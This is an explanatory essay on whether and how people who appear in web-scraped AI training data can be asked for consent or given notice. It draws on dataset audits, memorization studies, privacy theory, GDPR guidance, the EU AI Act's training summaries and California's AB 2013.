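# Consent and notice for people who appear in AI training data

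## How people come to be in AI training data

AI training data is the text, images, audio and video that developers use to build AI models, much of it copied from the public web. People write web pages and appear in them, so the copies contain names, faces, addresses, opinions and details of illnesses. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training data at more than 10 trillion tokens (chunks of text, often a few characters long) and more than a billion images, some of which show people.

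A data subject is a living person whom a piece of data identifies or could identify, whether or not that person wrote or published it. The term comes from data protection law, which in the EU is chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Names, pictures and contact details identify someone directly. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), also covers details that someone could realistically link to a person.

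Ines, an invented data subject, posted on a health forum in 2016 about her back operation. Two years later, a local newspaper named her in a story about a strike at the hospital where she works. A friend photographed her at a party and uploaded the picture to a photo-sharing site with her name in the caption.

### From the web page to the corpus

A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, finds the forum post by following a link to it. Large developers run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Almost everyone else starts from Common Crawl, an archive that a few people at a California nonprofit have been building since 2008. OpenAI also lists Common Crawl as a source for GPT-6 Astra.

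Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, traced the archive's history through interviews with its staff. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, left Google in 2007 because he worried that the company's data could make it a "monopoly of innovation", and he wanted small firms and researchers to have crawl data too. AI developers became the archive's main users only in recent years, and by then it was indispensable to them. More than 80% of the tokens used to train GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion every month. Baack stresses that it is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it, so Ines's post may or may not be there.

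The crawler may get the newspaper story even if it is behind a paywall. Many news sites send the full article to the browser before running the code that checks for a subscription. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, so it stores the complete text. The newspaper can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but Ines can't because she owns none of the three sites.

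Developers filter the raw archive before training on it, because it is full of menus, error messages, duplicates, pornography and abuse. They keep the languages they want, drop pages that contain words from a blocklist, apply rules of thumb (such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark), score pages with a classifier trained on text they consider good, and delete repeats. For GPT-3, filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

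Many developers use a ready-made corpus instead. C4, which Google made from Common Crawl, excludes every page containing a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities. Baack notes that this also removed innocuous pages from LGBTQIA+ communities. The research group EleutherAI made Pile-CC using a classifier that favoured pages similar to those Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times.

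Whether Ines's post is kept therefore depends on its language, vocabulary and style, and hardly at all on the fact that it describes her spine. Some corpus makers strip identifiers. The makers of FineWeb-2, which was built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, mask email addresses and public IP addresses. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report that describes the corpus, acknowledges that names and phone numbers may remain.

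Corpora for image models pair each picture with a caption, and the large public ones also begin with Common Crawl. One of the largest is DataComp CommonPool, which researchers released in April 2023. Its curators extracted image addresses from snapshots from 2014 to 2022, along with alt text, the description that websites attach for people who cannot see the picture. They downloaded 16.8 billion images, filtered out sexual and toxic material, ran a face detector, removed duplicates and kept 12.8 billion pairs.

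CommonPool's curators published a table of image addresses and captions, and anyone who wants the pictures runs a script that fetches each one from its host. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets. The curators meant CommonPool for academic research, but the licence on the table allows commercial use, and companies seldom disclose enough to show whether they trained on it. The developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have all disclosed training on parts of its predecessor, LAION-5B, which has 5 billion image-caption pairs and overlaps heavily with CommonPool.

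Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* that the extraction keeps the address of the image file but not the address of the page where the image appeared. If Ines's friend had written "please don't pass this on" beside the photo, nobody who downloads CommonPool would see it.

### One photo, three parties

Three kinds of people or companies have a stake in a web page, and people often treat them as one group. The site owner runs the website. The rightsholder owns the copyright in the text or picture, usually because they wrote or took it. The data subject is the person the text or picture is about.

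| | Site owner | Rightsholder | Data subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | the forum's operator | Ines | Ines |
| News story | the newspaper | usually the newspaper | Ines |
| Photo | the photo-sharing company | the friend who took it | Ines |

Ines holds two of the roles for the forum post, but every role for the photo belongs to someone else. Real cases are more complicated. Hong and colleagues add the uploader as a separate party, since the person who posts a picture may be neither its photographer nor its subject. The image file is often stored on the servers of a content delivery company with little visible connection to any of them. Lee and colleagues found ownership so hard to trace that they treated whoever placed an image on a web page as its owner.

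Their interests differ too. The newspaper may be glad to license its archive for money. The friend may want credit or payment for the picture, or may not care. Ines may want her name out of both, and a licence between the newspaper and an AI company does not help her.

It is also not obvious whom she should approach. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. A member of the LAION team replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

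### What an audit of CommonPool found

Hong and colleagues checked what personal information CommonPool contains. In April 2025 they downloaded its smallest release, 12.8 million image-text pairs drawn at random, or 0.1% of the whole. Of the links, 21.4% no longer led to an image. For the rest, they used software to read any text inside the images and a Microsoft tool to flag names, account numbers and similar details. The tool often mistook random digits for identity numbers, so they inspected the flagged items by hand.

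Researchers who audited CommonPool, an AI training dataset, found credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licences, US social security numbers, passports and birth certificates, some of them children's. They did not estimate how many such documents the dataset contains. They traced one military document showing a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool included a second copy from an image-hosting site, so deleting the original would not have kept the document out of the dataset.

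The researchers also estimated how many résumés of identifiable people the dataset contains. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could be downloaded and 805 were legible and appeared genuine. The researchers then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if a public profile or news item shared the name and at least three other details, which left 168 résumés. Scaling this up a thousandfold gives an estimate of 168,000 for the full dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. Some résumés listed disabilities, criminal records or government identity numbers, and some gave details of people other than the applicants, such as their referees and children.

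Faces are far more common. CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, though users can turn this off, and it misses any face the curators' detector didn't find. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none, and a manual check confirmed 854 as real human faces. At that rate, the full dataset contains 100 to 119 million images with faces that the blurring missed. Most of these faces are smaller than 400 square pixels and hard to recognise from the picture alone, but 52 of the 854 came with a name and 48 clearly showed a child under 13.

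Both estimates are lower bounds, because the searches worked mainly in English and excluded résumés whose owners had no public profile. The rates are still low, with one confirmed résumé in roughly 76,000 pairs. A curator could look through thousands of images without seeing a résumé, even though the dataset contains more than a hundred thousand of them.

The audit is also relevant to the common defence that the material was already public. One caption named a high school student attending a queer event. The student had given an interview and supplied the photo for a news article, very likely without thinking of AI training. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models for studying memorization, states more generally that people still have expectations of privacy about public information when someone repurposes it for training.

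### What the model keeps

In pretraining, the model predicts each token in the corpus from the tokens before it. A training program compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. Ines's post accounts for a few hundred of the trillions of predictions.

In post-training, which follows pretraining, people rate the model's answers, developers supply examples of good ones, and further training moves the model towards answers that raters prefer or that follow a set of written principles. Anthropic, in its notice on model training, describes this stage as helping to align outputs with human expectations and values. Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. Model values are the stable tendencies in what a model favours, refuses and pursues, as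 shown by its behaviour. Post-training starts from a model already trained on posts like Ines's.

A model trained on a post may not retain the post itself. "Models do not store text like a database," Anthropic writes, and that is a fair description for most text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separated what a model retains about its particular training data from the general patterns it has learned. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, and found that the models could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter.

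If that figure carries over to a model with 8 billion parameters, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes of specifics. Morris and colleagues cite one such model that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If its capacity were divided evenly across that text, a 200-word forum post would get around five bits, about enough to record a single letter of the alphabet. Training on the post shifts many parameters slightly, towards how people write about back pain, for example, and countless other texts shift the same parameters. The model has no entry for Ines that an engineer could look up, which is why removing her afterwards (unlearning) is hard. Morris and colleagues conclude that most modern models are trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably, from the model, whether an average item was in the corpus. A reliable check requires records of what went in.

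Models use more of their capacity on some training passages than on others, and they can memorize some well enough to reproduce them nearly word for word, including personal details. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models. They prompted each model with the words just before each detail in the original document. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6% of the details exactly, compared with 2.7% for the smallest model, and longer training raised the rate.

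Some of those completions could be good guesses, because an email address often combines a name and an employer that the preceding sentence has already given. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, show how much guessing can matter with short strings. They gave OLMo 2, an open model with a public corpus, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written too late to be in it. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it cannot have memorized. With 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. Long exact matches are therefore rare for Wikipedia passages, but they are good evidence of memorization.

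Models can memorize much more of some books than others. Cooper and colleagues measured the probability that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gives to each passage of a book, and compared it with the highest probability the model gives to any passage in a newer book by the same author. By this test, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and practically none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. Extracting the text is harder, as 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably yield only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

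For Ines, repetition probably matters most. Anthropic removes repeated passages before pretraining partly because this can make a model less likely to reproduce them. A model is unlikely to memorize a forum post that appears once, but more likely to memorize a news story that fifty sites have copied, each with small changes that defeat the duplicate filter. A model can also disclose something about her without having memorized a passage. The EDPB warns that models could infer further facts about people by combining their data with other people's.

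### Asking, telling and refusing

Consent is a person's agreement, given beforehand, to a particular use of their data. Notice means telling people that an organisation uses or will use their data, for what purpose, and what they can do about it. An opt-out allows the use unless someone acts to stop it. On the web, an opt-out is usually a machine-readable signal from a site or file. An objection is a data subject's request, under data protection law, that a named organisation stop using their data.

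Nobody in Ines's story asked for her consent, and the EDPB notes that scraping usually happens without people's knowledge. The forum, the newspaper and the photo-sharing company can each send an opt-out signal for their own reasons. Ines can object if she finds out which companies to write to.

Conversations with AI products are a second source of training data, and for these the company can ask the account holder for permission. Anthropic trains on chats from users who have opted in, chats that users submit as feedback, and chats it flags for breaking its rules. OpenAI may train on conversations with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. However, a chat may be about someone other than the account holder. If Ines's friend pastes one of her messages into a chatbot to ask what she meant by it, the company has a record of the friend's choice about training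 but not of any choice by Ines.

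## What would make consent meaningful at web scale

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this "moral magic", since consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) borrows the phrase to argue that most consent in privacy law has no such power, because people seldom understand or freely choose what they are said to have agreed to.

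Privacy laws use two models of consent. Under notice-and-choice, which is common in the US, an organisation posts a privacy notice and treats everyone who does not opt out as having agreed. Under express consent, people must do something to show agreement, such as ticking a box. The GDPR takes the second approach, defining consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, and organisations must be able to prove they obtained it. Philosophers usually require that consent be voluntary, informed and given by someone competent to decide.

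### Five conditions

Together, these sources give five conditions for meaningful consent. It has to be informed, specific, voluntary and revocable, and it has to come from the right person. Web-scale training makes all five hard to meet.

Consent is informed only if people know roughly what they are agreeing to. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines, they must at least be told who controls the data, what it will be used for, what type of data it is, that they can withdraw consent and, where relevant, about any automated decisions. Solove thinks people most need to know how likely the use is to harm them, which this list leaves out. For a general-purpose model, nobody can tell them that, because the developer doesn't know which companies will build products on it or what users will ask it about people with a particular health condition, such as a bad back.

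Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) argued in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* that a notice detailed enough to inform people would overwhelm even savvy users, because the practices it described were "volatile and indeterminate". Shorter notices don't seem to help either. Solove cites an experiment in which simplifying a privacy notice had essentially no effect on how well people understood it. He also cites a survey in which 52% of respondents wrongly believed that a privacy policy guarantees confidentiality. Solove himself has studied privacy for more than 25 years and still can't say with confidence whether to use a smart doorbell.

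Specific consent means a separate opt-in for each purpose. "Training AI" covers many purposes, since the same model can translate letters, write adverts and screen job applicants. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) describe consent to training as a binary choice between agreeing to every future use of the model and staying out entirely. Developers can also train later models on the output of earlier ones, and by then nobody can trace whose work made that output possible.

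Consent is voluntary only if people can refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. Scraping puts no pressure on Ines to consent, because nobody asks her. If websites did ask, the health forum could make consent to training a condition of posting, and Ines would have to choose between getting advice about her back and keeping control over what she wrote. In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog (2025) consider a system in which websites collect consent from their users and sell access to the data. They reject it because people would click "accept" to get the service, and companies would then trade the data in "backroom deals" without involving users.

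The person who accepts a site's terms is often not the person whose consent is needed. Ines's friend can accept the photo-sharing site's terms, but the face in the picture is Ines's. If Ines's forum post names her surgeon, she can consent for herself but not for the surgeon. Children can't give valid consent to something this complicated, and CommonPool contains their faces and identity documents.

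People can take back revocable consent, though usually only for future uses. Solove considers this an essential safeguard, since someone who agreed without understanding can at least change their mind. Training makes it much less effective because removing someone's data from a trained model is so hard. Developers can leave the data out of the next model, but the existing one may stay in use for years. As Solove and Hartzog point out, people also can't withdraw consent from a scraper they have never heard of.

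In its draft guidelines of July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concludes that consent "would most probably not be an applicable legal basis" for scraping, because scrapers have no direct relationship with the people in their data and most probably cannot identify and ask each of them beforehand. Under the draft, people who put their data on a public page have not thereby consented to scraping for a specific purpose, and a website's lack of a robots.txt file is not consent either. Developers therefore tend to rely on legitimate interest, which does not require consent. The Board bases its conclusion on these practical obstacles and does not address whether people would be owed a say if asking them were easy.

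### What it would cost to ask

In the following illustrative calculation, a corpus names 500 million living people and one developer tries to ask them all for consent. The notice length is the average for privacy notices in a 2008 study that Solove cites, and the other inputs are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find each person's contact details | 5 minutes of staff time at $30 an hour | 42 million hours, or $1.25 billion |
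| Each person reads the notice | 2,514 words at 250 words a minute | 84 million hours of reading |
| Fifty developers ask separately | 50 such notices per person | about 8 hours of reading per person |

Money is not the main obstacle. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) quotes an estimate that the major AI companies had spent about $1 billion on content licences, and forecasts that they will spend more than a trillion dollars on AI development in the coming years. A company with a share of that budget could pay for the search.

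Finding the right people would be harder. Five minutes each is probably optimistic, given that Hong and colleagues could trace only about a fifth of CommonPool's genuine-looking résumés to a person online, and résumés contain far more information about a person than most web pages do. To ask everyone, the developer would also have to compile a directory linking hundreds of millions of names to addresses, which many people would mind more than the training.

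If a developer asked everyone in its training data for consent, most of them wouldn't answer. Solove cites a survey in which 0.5% of bank customers had used their right to opt out of data sharing, and a study in which making people click "I agree" beside a set of terms raised readership by only 1%. The default would therefore decide the outcome, because the developer would lose almost everyone's data if it treated silence as refusal and keep almost everyone's if it treated silence as agreement.

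### When other people say yes

Suppose everyone did answer, and Ines refused while ten thousand other back patients agreed. A model trained on their posts would learn how recovery usually goes, which jobs patients give up and which painkillers they come to depend on. Given a few facts about Ines, it could make much the same guesses about her as if she had agreed too. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that this undermines consent as a protection, because an organisation can infer things about people who refuse from what it learns from those who agree.

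How much this matters depends on why Ines refused. Leaving out her post keeps the model from memorizing her words, and keeps her name and what she wrote about her spine out of a corpus that strangers can download. It does little to stop inferences about her, so refusing protects her less than she might think.

Individual choices are also a poor way to manage effects on groups. Solove and Hartzog object that consent ignores harm to marginalised communities, which no single member can prevent by refusing. They also see a drawback to restricting scraping: if privacy law blocked it in the EU but not in the US, models would learn disproportionately from American data. Neither effect gives Ines much reason to allow or refuse the use of her own post, since one post makes almost no difference.

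Solove concludes that the law should treat most privacy consent as "murky", a weak permission that regulators could overturn. Anyone relying on it would have duties to obtain it appropriately, to avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them and to avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. Solove would keep consent because having the government decide every use of personal data would take away choices that some people want, such as trading data for a discount.

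He also warns that stricter consent can backfire. A company with a recorded click from every user may feel entitled to do more with the data than one that knows its permission is doubtful. For AI training, this suggests that a developer should still have to keep Ines's medical details from leaking, even if she ticked a box on the health forum.

### Judging the flow of information

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a standard that doesn't depend on individual choice, which she calls contextual integrity. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that each social setting has its own norms about information. A use respects privacy if it is appropriate to the setting the information came from and follows that setting's norms for passing it on. Applying the theory means asking who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what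 terms it moves.

Ines posted details of her operation on a patients' forum, on the understanding that other patients would use them to help one another. When a crawler copies the post, the words and author stay the same, but the recipient and terms change. The post being public doesn't justify this, because the forum's norms never covered passing it to an AI company. Adding a sentence to the forum's privacy policy wouldn't fix the problem. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum argues that notice and consent has a "fundamental flaw": it assumes that people can understand everything relevant when they strike a deal with a data gatherer. She wants rules for each context about what websites may collect and with whom they may share it.

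*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, calls contextual integrity perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. The theory is harder to apply to training than to a doctor who gossips about patients, because patients' forums in 2016 had no norm about language models. Someone has to decide whether to extend the old norms or write new ones. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, also discusses raw data, such as bare GPS coordinates, that seem to escape privacy norms because they appear to have no meaning. One could say the same of a post that survives only as tiny changes to billions of parameters.

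Norms also shift, so if companies scrape for long enough, people will come to expect it, and a theory based on expectations might then justify it. In its draft, the EDPB accepts that people may know that others reuse what they post, but says they cannot be taken to expect this for every purpose and every kind of data. It adds that telling people about a use does not make it one they can reasonably expect. In an approach close to Nissenbaum's, the EDPB instead considers what kind of site the data came from, how public the post was, whether the site tried to keep crawlers out and who the person is.

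### Does learning from public text need consent?

All of this assumes that training on someone's words requires their permission, even though reading them does not. A doctor who reads hundreds of posts on Ines's forum and gives better advice as a result has not wronged the people who wrote them. If training is like reading, a developer that trains on those posts without asking has not wronged them either.

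The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, has made a related argument about collection, calling web scraping "simply machine-automated web browsing". Pluralistic's *How To Think About Scraping* says that scraping is good and gives linguistics as an example. For most of the field's history, researchers studying speech had to record people and pay a student to transcribe the tapes, so they learned far more about formal prose than about how people talk. Asking every speaker on the web for permission would bring back much of that expense.

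Solove and Hartzog reply that scale changes the nature of scraping. To build a facial recognition system, Clearview AI scraped more than three billion images, which nobody could have collected by hand. Solove and Hartzog also cite a US Supreme Court case about FBI compilations of criminal records. The court saw "a vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and a computerised summary in one place.

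Both of those examples are databases in which someone can look a person up. A training corpus is also one, or close to one, and the passports and résumés in CommonPool are a good reason to take the reply seriously. The reply also applies to details that a model has memorized, but much less to the general patterns it learns, because the model retains almost nothing of a typical post. The comparison with reading is strongest for those general patterns. It is weak for the copying and sharing that happen before training, because a doctor who reads the forum doesn't keep a copy of every post and publish the collection.

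Consent therefore matters more at some stages than at others. There is a strong case for asking Ines before someone publishes a corpus with her name in it or sells a product that answers questions about her. The case is weaker for a model that learns how people describe back pain from her and millions of others.

### A fair chance to refuse

If asking everyone is impossible and the harm to most people is small, it may be enough to let people say no. Refusal also scales better than agreement, because a person who has decided against all AI training doesn't need to read every notice. Solove doubts that software could ever make people's privacy choices for them, since each choice requires weighing particular risks and benefits, but he concedes that a blanket refusal is easy to automate.

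The record so far is poor, however. Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to follow users around the web, drew much attention at first but became irrelevant. Neither the US nor the EU enforced it. When Solove wrote, it was still unclear whether California's newer version, Global Privacy Control, would do better.

Brookings argues that using copyrighted work should require explicit opt-in from rightsholders, not just a chance to opt out. Copyright normally requires permission first, and an opt-out system reverses this by allowing the use until the owner objects. The internet engineer Mark Nottingham calls the change "a significant practical shift in power". Rightsholders at least know what they have published, but Ines may not know that the photo is online, and relying on her to opt out would be unfair if she doesn't.

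### Deciding as a group

A legislature could decide for everyone. Solove and Hartzog propose that the law allow mass scraping of personal data only where it serves the public interest, with safeguards against harm and procedures that give the people affected adequate representation. They oppose a complete ban because it would hamper journalists and researchers and favour large platforms that already hold their own users' data.

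Smaller organizations could also bargain. A patients' association might let developers train on its forum if they removed names and used the posts only for medical models. For some material, a group decision may be the only suitable one. Hutiri and colleagues note that folk songs often have no traceable author and that the communities that cherish them may not regard them as anyone's property.

These methods authorise a use without everyone's consent. A law would bind Ines even if she had voted against it, so its legitimacy depends on a fair process and on how it treats people with more to lose, such as a patient whose employer doesn't know about an illness. Collective bodies can deal with inference and effects on groups, which individual consent cannot. But while musicians have unions and newspapers have trade associations, nobody represents people who happen to appear in other people's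 photographs.

### Asking at each use

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose checking consent each time someone uses a model, as well as when a developer trains it. In their design, one AI agent reads the user's request and picks out the people and works it refers to. A second agent looks them up in a consent registry, a database of the conditions that rightsholders have set. The model produces the output only if the request meets those conditions, and the system refuses requests that refer to anyone or anything not in the registry.

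In one example of how a registry would work, a user requests the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. The request fails because the song has no entry and because the conditions on Grimes's voice let users combine it with their own recordings and lyrics but not with other people's songs. Those conditions come from a pilot scheme that Grimes ran with two music companies. Rightsholders could change or revoke their conditions, set an end date and see who had asked to use their work.

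This handles specific and revocable consent far better than a single decision before training. But it is only a design, and Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how accurate such checks would be. They also offer no solution for generic requests. A user who asks for "a sad folk song" names nobody, so the system has no one to ask for consent, though the result may draw on thousands of singers.

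The proposal is for artists and other rightsholders. If it were extended to people like Ines, a chatbot would decline to discuss her unless she had agreed. That might give her most of what she wants, although her forum post would still be in the corpus. The chatbot would also decline to discuss a corrupt mayor who had not agreed. To distinguish Ines from everyone else with the same name, the registry would have to hold a good deal of personal data about all of them.

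### Five tests for any procedure

No procedure is likely to meet all five conditions for everyone on the web, but some come much closer than others. The tests below restate the conditions as questions about what happens to one person. They don't cover inferences about a person drawn from other people's data, or effects on groups, because only rules that bind everyone can address those.

1. Does the data subject find out before training, in terms that explain what could happen to them?
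2. Does the choice belong to the data subject, or to someone with a good claim to act for them, rather than to whoever owns the website?
3. Can the person allow one use and refuse another, such as search but not training?
4. Can the person refuse once, at little cost, without losing a service or having to contact every developer?
5. Does a refusal, even a late one, change what developers train on or what the model produces, and can an outsider check that it did?

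## Telling people their data is used

Ines can't refuse a use of her data that she has never heard of. A developer that crawls the web has her words and sometimes her name, but usually no address to write to. The EU and California both require developers to publish information about their training data. Developers can do this without contacting Ines, so she has to find them herself.

### Article 14 and its exception

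Article 14 of the GDPR applies when an organisation gets personal data from somewhere other than the person the data describes. A developer that scrapes someone's forum post must tell that person who the developer is, what kinds of personal data it has about them, where it got the data, why and on what legal ground it uses the data, and what rights they have. It must normally do this within a month.

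The developer doesn't have to tell people individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The regulation mentions archiving, research and statistics in particular. In its draft guidelines of July 2026, the EDPB accepts that there may be other cases, but says organisations with other purposes should not routinely rely on the exception. A developer that wants to use the exception must weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not knowing. It should consider how many people there are, how old the data is and what safeguards it has adopted. It does this for the dataset as a whole, so it doesn't have to consider Ines's post separately.

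Article 11 also exempts developers from having to identify the people in their data just to comply with the GDPR, if they have no other need to identify them. Several rights, including the right to see one's own data, then apply only to people who supply enough information to identify themselves. Ines might have to send a company her forum username to find out whether it has her post.

A developer that uses the exception must still publish the information Article 14 requires, for instance in a privacy policy on its website. Under the draft, this includes a precise indication of the sources and a description of the crawler. If a full list of sources would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, the developer should list as many as it can and explain what types it left out and why. The EDPB also considers it good practice, where possible, to provide a searchable list of the domains and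 page addresses scraped, with the dates of collection. With such a list, Ines could search for the forum's address and learn that a developer had copied it in, say, March 2025.

Many developers train on a corpus that someone else scraped. The EDPB recommends that these developers say how to contact whoever collected the data, and considers it good practice to link to that organisation's website and explain how it collected the data.

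### Old forum posts and a closed group

In one of the draft's two worked examples of the exception, a developer collects a very large volume of social media and forum posts going back 20 years. The posts contain no direct identifiers, and the developer has no channel for contacting the people who wrote them. Contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, so a clear, easy-to-find notice on the developer's website is enough.

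In the other example, a company wants to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. It collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, along with their full names, email addresses and participant numbers. The company must notify each person, because the data is recent and the company can contact them.

Ines's case fits neither example well. The developer with the old forum posts also takes protective measures, such as excluding pages that directly identify people, which would remove the newspaper story and the captioned photo. Neither example covers a developer that keeps millions of such pages, some of which show an email address.

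Judging the dataset as a whole also favours developers that collect more. A company that scrapes one patients' group may have to write to every member. If it also scrapes ten million other pages, it could argue that a public notice is enough, although the members are no harder to reach.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises the draft for reading the exception so narrowly that commercial training hardly qualifies. The example of the old forum posts suggests otherwise, since the AI developer in it can use the exception. The paper also objects that the guidelines "restate obligations that assume knowledge". That objection is harder to answer, because a developer can't know whose data a broad crawl will bring in until it has run.

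### The EU's training summaries

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, separately requires developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on, using an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets different levels of detail for different data sources.

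| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets, including Common Crawl | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| The developer's own crawling | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of website, and a list of the largest domains |
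| Users' data | Whether the developer trained on it, and which services it came from |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. Developers give the overall size of the corpus only in broad bands. OpenAI reported the top bands on the form for GPT-6 Astra's text and images.

The list of domains is the part most likely to help Ines. Developers must name the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer crawled 20 million domains, it would have to list 2 million, and a busy health forum might well be among them. A start-up's list of 1,000 would almost certainly leave the forum out. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement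 for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether developers should rank text and images separately or together, and how they should measure size.

A larger gap is that the list covers only what the developer crawled itself or had crawled on its behalf. If the forum post came from Common Crawl, the developer names Common Crawl and doesn't have to list any of the domains in it.

The Commission limited the detail partly to protect trade secrets. The European Federation of Journalists, which had repeatedly asked for more, criticises the result in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors*. The Commission recommends that developers tell people who ask whether they trained on content from a domain that isn't on the list. Answering is voluntary, and the recommendation refers to works that rightsholders have put online, so it helps the friend who took the party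 photo more than it helps Ines.

The summary is also not meant to replace the notice that the GDPR requires. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers readers to developers' privacy statements for details about personal data.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but not whether a particular work was in the training data.

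### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems offered to people in the state, including free ones and those released since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics a developer must cover on its website, including the sources or owners of its datasets, the number of data points, when it collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The developer can answer the last question with a yes, which would be true of almost any dataset taken from the web.

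The California law prescribes no format and no penalty of its own. Shen, Liu and colleagues write in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that the state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. They point out that a frank summary could expose a developer to copyright or privacy suits that cost far more, so it may be rational not to comply. PYMNTS reported in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and left out details of particular datasets. OpenAI's filing groups the data for all its systems into sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018.

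xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. It argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and amounts to taking its property by making it reveal trade secrets. According to Popular AI, the company says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than other speech. xAI had to show that it was likely to win, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that it would. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November 2026, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The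 court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

California defends the summaries as product information that helps people compare AI systems and judge where the systems' biases might come from. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief the institute filed to support users' informed choices. These are good reasons to tell Grok's users about its training data, but Ines could be in that data without having used Grok.

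### What Ines could learn from a summary

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for EU summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from other developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored them against 242 criteria in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026).

Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with full marks for its section on public datasets. The form asks for links to the large public datasets, so Ines could in principle download them and search for her name or a sentence from her post. She would need a lot of storage and some programming skill, unless someone had already built a search tool. Finding the post would still not prove that the model was trained on it, because the developer might have filtered it out.

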